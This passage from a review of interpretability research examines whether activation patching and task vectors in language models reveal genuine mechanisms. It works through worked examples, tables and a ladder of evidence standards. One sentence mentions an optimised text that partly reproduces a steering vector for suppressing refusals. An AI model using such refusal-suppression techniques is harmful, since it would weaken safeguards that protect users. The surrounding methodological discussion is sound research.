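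In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that a patch can also work through a route that carries no relevant information in ordinary runs. They studied patches that change an activation along one direction $v$ and leave the rest of it alone:

$$h' = h_{\text{recipient}} + \big((h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{recipient}})^\top v\big)\,v$$

Take an activation with only two numbers. The first differs between donor and recipient, but no later layer reads it. The second can change the output, but is 0 in every ordinary run. If the donor's activation is $(1, 0)$, the recipient's is $(-1, 0)$ and $v$ is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, then

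$$h' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, so the output changes, even though the donor and recipient had the same second number. The patch has turned a difference that doesn't affect the output into one that does. Copying the whole activation would have given $(1, 0)$ and left the output unchanged.

The researchers looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the task where the model has to choose between two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it produces the intended output. The direction was supposed to encode which of the two names comes first. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, with anything over 100% meaning that the preference reversed on average:

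| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the "unread part" of a direction is the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. For the residual stream, it is the part that doesn't affect where the three main name-copying heads attend. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the unread part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. The researchers even found an effective MLP direction with DAS after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that finding an effective direction doesn't by itself show what the MLP has learned.

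Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the MLP patch as a failure to find anything, because it flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They also criticise measuring the change in the model's preference, because a patch can remove half of the preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 50% shift matters because several components often share a signal, and three such shifts would flip the answer.

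Makelov's group had reported the same effect in factual recall, where the reply by Wu and colleagues seems stronger. Makelov's group trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction need only make the model return the donor's answer, and would probably not work for other facts.

The two groups also disagree about a toy network that computes $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Patching the third number from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ gives an output of 5. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes $h$ to $(3, 2, 1)$ and also gives 5, but through the second number, which is normally 0. Wu and colleagues took the third direction, which everyone agrees is genuine, and removed the part that the output does not read. The output fell to 1.8, leaving only 20% of the effect, so this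 test would reject a correct explanation.

This result depends on scaling. Removing the unread part shortens the direction, and the calculation uses the shortened version. If the direction is rescaled to length 1, the result is 5 again. (According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic shows that it makes the loss smaller.) The dormant direction also gives 5 after the same two steps, because a network with one output reads only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates genuine directions from dormant ones.

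Wu and colleagues got similar results to Makelov and colleagues, with about 70% of answers flipped in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, but the two groups disagree about how to interpret them. Makelov and colleagues admit that there is no agreed definition of the true explanation. They also admit that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but they consider this unlikely, partly because random weights give the same result. Wu's group sees such cases as facts about the geometry of representations, which a good method should find.

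Overwriting the whole residual stream avoids the two-number problem because the patch copies both numbers. Makelov's group also recommend the residual stream because earlier components can't bypass it at the patched position. A trained vector lacks this protection, since gradient descent can push directly along a dormant direction.

### Activations that the model never produces

A difference of averages can also set off a dormant route. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with three hidden units:

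$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. The ordinary A inputs are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and the ordinary B inputs are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The average of A minus the average of B is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to either B input changes the answer to A:

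| Input | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B input plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The first B input reaches class A only through $u_3$, which is zero for all four ordinary inputs. The second reaches class A in the same way as an ordinary A input. Accuracy is 100%, so it can't be used to distinguish these two cases.

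Grant and colleagues found that several common interventions move activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless when the change doesn't affect later layers, and harmful when it activates a route that the model doesn't normally use. An unusual route may not matter, though, if the claim is only that a vector can control the output. They recommend reporting how far the patched activations diverge from natural ones and testing the intervention in several contexts, because a change that has no effect in one context may alter the answer in another.

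An activation copied from a few-shot run occurs naturally, but patching places it in a zero-shot context it did not come from. Adding a vector usually produces even less natural activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random or difference-of-means vector at every token almost surely gives activations that no prompt could produce exactly. A prompt might still come close enough to have the same effect. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searched for text that would imitate a steering vector's activations when placed after a prompt. The text reproduced a vector for answering in German almost perfectly, but only partly reproduced one for suppressing refusals.

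In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often interventions work through the wrong route. They built such routes into four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. After an intervention succeeded, the researchers switched the routes off to see whether the success had depended on them. The tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she".

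Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect successes that used the wrong route. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at picking out these successes, where 0.5 is chance, so they tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. It worked better to limit each later MLP neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the decision survived. This method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of neurons was unusual.

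When the optimisation method DAS was trained on a model with visible planted routes, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those routes. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions, including whole-activation patches and added mean differences, depended on neurons outside their usual range. This is reassuring for extracted task vectors, but the check for out-of-range neurons can miss successes that come through the wrong route. In the models with planted routes, it caught 80–94% of wrong-route successes that involved unusual values in single neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations of values.

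Liu and Chen also tried DAS in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B with the most obvious directions excluded. It rarely succeeded on the verb task, and about 30% of those successes depended on neurons outside their usual range. It is unknown whether the model ever uses those routes naturally. The results are another reason to trust a trained task vector less than an extracted one, though neither task in the planted-route tests involved learning from examples.

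### Vectors that steer although the answer isn't readable

Li and colleagues found task information that classifiers could read but that didn't transfer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports the reverse. Its task vector was the difference between average final-token activations in few-shot and zero-shot prompts, and this vector was added to zero-shot prompts. The paper then used the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate activation into words as if it came from the last layer, to check whether the answer was readable from the zero-shot run without the vector.

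A task counted as steerable if accuracy with the vector exceeded 10%. It counted as readable if, at some layer, the answer's first token was among the top ten candidates for more than 10% of queries. The 72 combinations of task and model came out like this:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

The researchers had expected most mismatches to fall in the upper-right cell. To see whether the ten cases in the lower-left cell were due to a weak reading method, they trained a small neural network, or probe, to read the answers. It recovered the answer in five of the ten. As a control, they trained the same network on shuffled answers. This control was essential for object colours. The real probe had the right colour in its top ten for 82–88% of queries, but the control did at least as well because there are only a few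 common colours.

The steering and reading scores come from different runs, which makes the finding less paradoxical. If a task vector starts a computation in later layers, as Todd and colleagues proposed, injecting it should produce answers that weren't readable before the injection.

The most striking example also contains an apparent discrepancy. On capital cities, steering in Llama 3.1 8B reached 88%, but the answer was readable with the logit lens for at most 5.6% of queries without the vector and 7.8% with it. In the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual prediction, so if the 7.8% covers that layer, the steered model can't have been about to name the capital in most cases. Scoring may explain the discrepancy, since a steered answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens test checked only for the answer's first token. In Mistral's instruction-tuned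 model, by contrast, steering raised the readable share from 1.2% to 91.8% on object colours.

Steering also worked best on tasks that a model already did well without examples (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87), and *Steerable but Not Decodable* concludes that the vectors redirect existing abilities. The prompts named the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vectors may have supplied the answer format more than the task itself. A vector can therefore work without containing the answer or even the whole task, so failing to read an answer from it is no reason to dismiss it.

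### Comparing the output with an exactly known predictor

For antonyms, nobody knows what probabilities an ideal model should give. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, avoided this problem by training two-layer transformers on artificial sequences. Each sequence came from one of $K$ Markov chains with ten states. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, according to a fixed table of probabilities. With enough training on a moderate number of chains, the network learned to recognise which chain a sequence came from and apply that chain's table.

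The second attention layer averages information about neighbouring pairs of states over the whole sequence, and its output is the proposed task vector. In a network trained on 128 chains, the researchers saved this output at every position of a donor sequence and used it to overwrite the same layer's output on a recipient sequence from another chain. The recipient's states therefore indicated a different task from the one the vector carried.

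If the vector carries the task and nothing else, the patched network should infer the chain from the donor and take the current state $s$ from the recipient. The ideal probability of the next state $\tau$ is then

$$\hat{\pi}(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k \mid \text{donor sequence})\; T^{(k)}(\tau \mid s)$$

where $T^{(k)}(\tau \mid s)$ is the probability that chain $k$ moves from $s$ to $\tau$. Other explanations predict different numbers. If the patch copied the donor's answer, the output would match the donor's chain applied to the *donor's* current state. If it did nothing, the output would match the recipient's chain and state. Gibson and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the network's output and such predictors, and found that the patched network behaved like the one that combines the donor's chain with the recipient's state.

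A low KL divergence from the ideal predictor is stronger evidence than high accuracy because it depends on every probability, not only the top answer. Suppose the right chain moves to state 2 with probability 70% and to state 3 with probability 30%. A patched network that gives 51% and 49% has the same top answer and therefore the same accuracy, but its KL divergence from the ideal predictor is 0.07 instead of 0. A damaged network, or one that has learned a similar task, is unlikely to match the correct probabilities over many different states and chains.

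The experiment also shows how a true negative could arise, because a network can learn from its context without forming a task vector. When the same kind of network is trained on many more chains, it stops identifying the chain. Instead, it finds earlier occurrences of the current state and predicts whatever followed them. The second attention layer's output then depends on the current state, so copying that output would presumably transfer the donor's prediction rather than a reusable task.

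Two-layer networks on ten states are very different from a language model, and the patch replaced a layer's output at every position. But part of the test still applies to language models. An experimenter can compare the patched model's probabilities for "wide" with those the same model gives for "wide" after ten antonym examples. The vector is supposed to reproduce this few-shot output, even though the output is not an ideal predictor.

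### Claims from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The injection changes the output | A comparison with unpatched runs on held-out queries |
| The vector's content makes the model answer correctly here | Null, random and wrong-task vectors at the same position, layer and strength |
| The model performs this task and not a similar one | Queries on which the rival tasks have different answers |
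| Ordinary few-shot runs contain a usable form of the task | A vector extracted from such runs, not trained, and a check that later layers stay within their usual range |
| The model relies on this activation in few-shot runs | Another task's vector, put in its place, changes the task, and removing the activation along with any backups destroys the behaviour |
| This vector is the only route from the examples to the answer | The patched probabilities match the few-shot ones even against conflicting examples, and cutting every other route from the examples does no harm |

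Most of the published task-vector experiments support the first two claims, and some support the third. Hendel and colleagues' competing examples partly support the fifth for a few pairs of tasks. Gibson and colleagues come closest to supporting the last, in a network small enough for them to trace the connections between its parts.

Stronger negative claims also need more evidence. Even if patching fails at every single position, that is weak evidence unless the same code succeeds on another task. The claim that a model has no transferable representation of the task also requires that patching fail at several positions at once and in other prompt formats. Ideally, there would also be positive evidence of how the model does the task instead, such as the lookup mechanism in the small transformers.
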